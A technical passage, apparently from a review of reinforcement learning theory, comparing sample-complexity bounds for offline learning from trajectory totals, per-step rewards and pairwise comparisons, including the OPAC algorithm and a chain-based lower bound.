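Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is no harder than learning from per-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in H, and leave open how large these factors are. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* determines the factor for noisy totals. In its setting, each step's reward lies in [0, 1], and each label lies in [0, H] and equals the trajectory's total reward on average. The recording policy is again Markov.

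The algorithm, OPAC, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. To evaluate the current policy π, it chooses a value function f and a per-step reward r together to minimise

Σ_h average of [f_h(s_h, π) − f_h(s_h, a_h)] + β L_value(f, r) + β L_labels(r).

Here f_h(s_h, π) is the average of f_h over the actions π might take in s_h. The first term measures how much higher f's values are for π's actions than for the recorded ones, so minimising it makes the evaluation pessimistic. The second measures how inconsistent f is with r, and the third is the squared error in predicting the labels. Chen, Jia and colleagues fit values and rewards jointly in much the same way online, but favour optimistic values.

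OPAC then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f_h(s, a)/η), where η controls the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After K rounds, it returns one of its K policies at random. If K is at least as large as the number of recorded trajectories, the guarantee is

H⁴ C_sa / ε² trajectories,

up to logarithmic factors, where C_sa refers only to the best policy. The function classes must contain the true reward and satisfy completeness conditions like those in the online version.

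A matching lower bound comes from the earlier version of the chain in which each step's two actions earn (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2 and the label is 0 or H. Its size follows from a short calculation:

1. Changing one action changes the total by Δ, and therefore the probability of the high label by Δ/H.
2. The average of n labels that are high about half the time fluctuates by about 1/√n. Detecting a change of Δ/H therefore takes about H²/Δ² episodes.
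3. With fewer episodes, the learner chooses the wrong action at a constant fraction of the H steps. Each mistake costs Δ, so its policy falls short by ε of order HΔ.
4. Substituting Δ = ε/H gives H²/Δ² = H⁴/ε².

The theorem assumes at least 64H² trajectories, which in this calculation keeps Δ at or below about 1/8. State-action coverage is at most 2 and the transitions are deterministic, so neither poor coverage nor an unfamiliar environment explains how much data is needed.

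The next table puts the bounds on the same scale, with totals in [0, H], and omits constants and logarithms. Jia and colleagues assume totals in [0, 1], so rescaling multiplies their bound by H². The last column uses H = 10, C_sa = 2 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the range of totals.

| Feedback and type of bound | Trajectories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact totals, guarantee of Jia and colleagues | H⁵ C_sa/ε² | 200,000 |
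| Noisy totals, guarantee for OPAC | H⁴ C_sa/ε² | 20,000 |
| Noisy totals, lower bound | H⁴/ε² | 10,000 |
| Per-step rewards, earlier lower bound | H³/ε² | 1,000 |
| Per-step rewards, sufficient on the chain | H²/ε² | 100 |

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* compares H⁴/ε² with the H³/ε² lower bound for per-step rewards and attributes the extra factor of H to having one label per trajectory instead of H. But a lower bound for per-step rewards can't show that they require less data. The chain does show this, because a learner that sees each step's reward can tell the two actions apart after about 1/Δ² episodes, or H²/ε², while a learner that sees only a single label per trajectory needs H² times as many.

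If the noise were independent across steps, the penalty would be smaller, as with online learning from totals, and the same calculation would give H³/ε².

The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than their powers of H suggest, because the upper bound omits logarithms of the numbers of candidate rewards, value functions and policies. In the hard version of the chain, the better action at each step is unknown, so there are 2^H possible rewards, and the logarithm of this number is of order H. Averaging the labels separately for each action at each step achieves H⁴/ε² on the chain, so any remaining gap there comes from the general guarantee.

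The lower bound covers only C_sa up to 2, so it doesn't prove that the amount of data needed grows with C_sa, though the calculation suggests that it does. If the records contain the better action only once in every C episodes at some steps, detecting the difference there takes C times as many episodes.

### From totals to comparisons

Jia and colleagues extend their result to comparisons by fitting the per-step rewards with logistic regression. For total rewards in [0, V], the guarantee requires about H³V²e^(4V)C_sa/ε² pairs, up to logarithms of the size of the function class. The factor e^(4V) is 55 when V = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ when V = 10. The corresponding factor in FREEHAND's guarantee, κ², is 26 and 5 × 10⁸ for the same values of V. Jia and colleagues call exponential dependence a fundamental feature of the Bradley–Terry model, but they cite only other upper bounds that contain it, which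 doesn't prove that it is unavoidable.

They prove a similar bound for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The bound applies to deterministic environments and assumes that no policy in the class makes a trajectory more than e^(V/β) times as likely as the recording policy does, where β is the weight on a penalty for moving away from the recording policy. This assumption already limits trajectory coverage, although the limit can be very large (about 22,000 when V = 1 and β = 0.1).

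The learner can also use recorded comparisons of two actions in the same state, which lower the curvature constant as described earlier. Zhan and colleagues show that, for additive rewards, the data must then cover states and actions but not whole trajectories. If the best action in every state beats the others by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed grows only as 1/ε.

OPAC also works with comparisons of whole trajectories after one change, which is to replace the squared error on labels with the logistic loss on verdicts. The probability that τ₁ beats τ₂ is σ(γ[r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)]), where γ is fixed. The guarantee becomes

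(1 + 1/α)(H⁴ + cH) C_sa / ε² pairs,

up to logarithmic factors. The constants α and c describe the comparison model over returns from 0 to H. The theorem treats that model as fixed, but the range of returns grows with H, so the constants may change with H too.

There is no matching lower bound for comparisons, and the lower bound for noisy totals doesn't automatically apply to them. In the hard version of the chain with H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, all totals lie between 4.5 and 5.5, so comparisons stay on the steep part of the link function. If γ = 1, changing one action in an otherwise even comparison changes the probability of winning by Δ/4, or 2.5 percentage points, compared with one point for the label of 0 or H. Detecting this change takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons, or H²/ε², as long as ε is at most about 1. If γ = 1/H, the change is only Δ/(4H), so the calculation again gives H⁴/ε².
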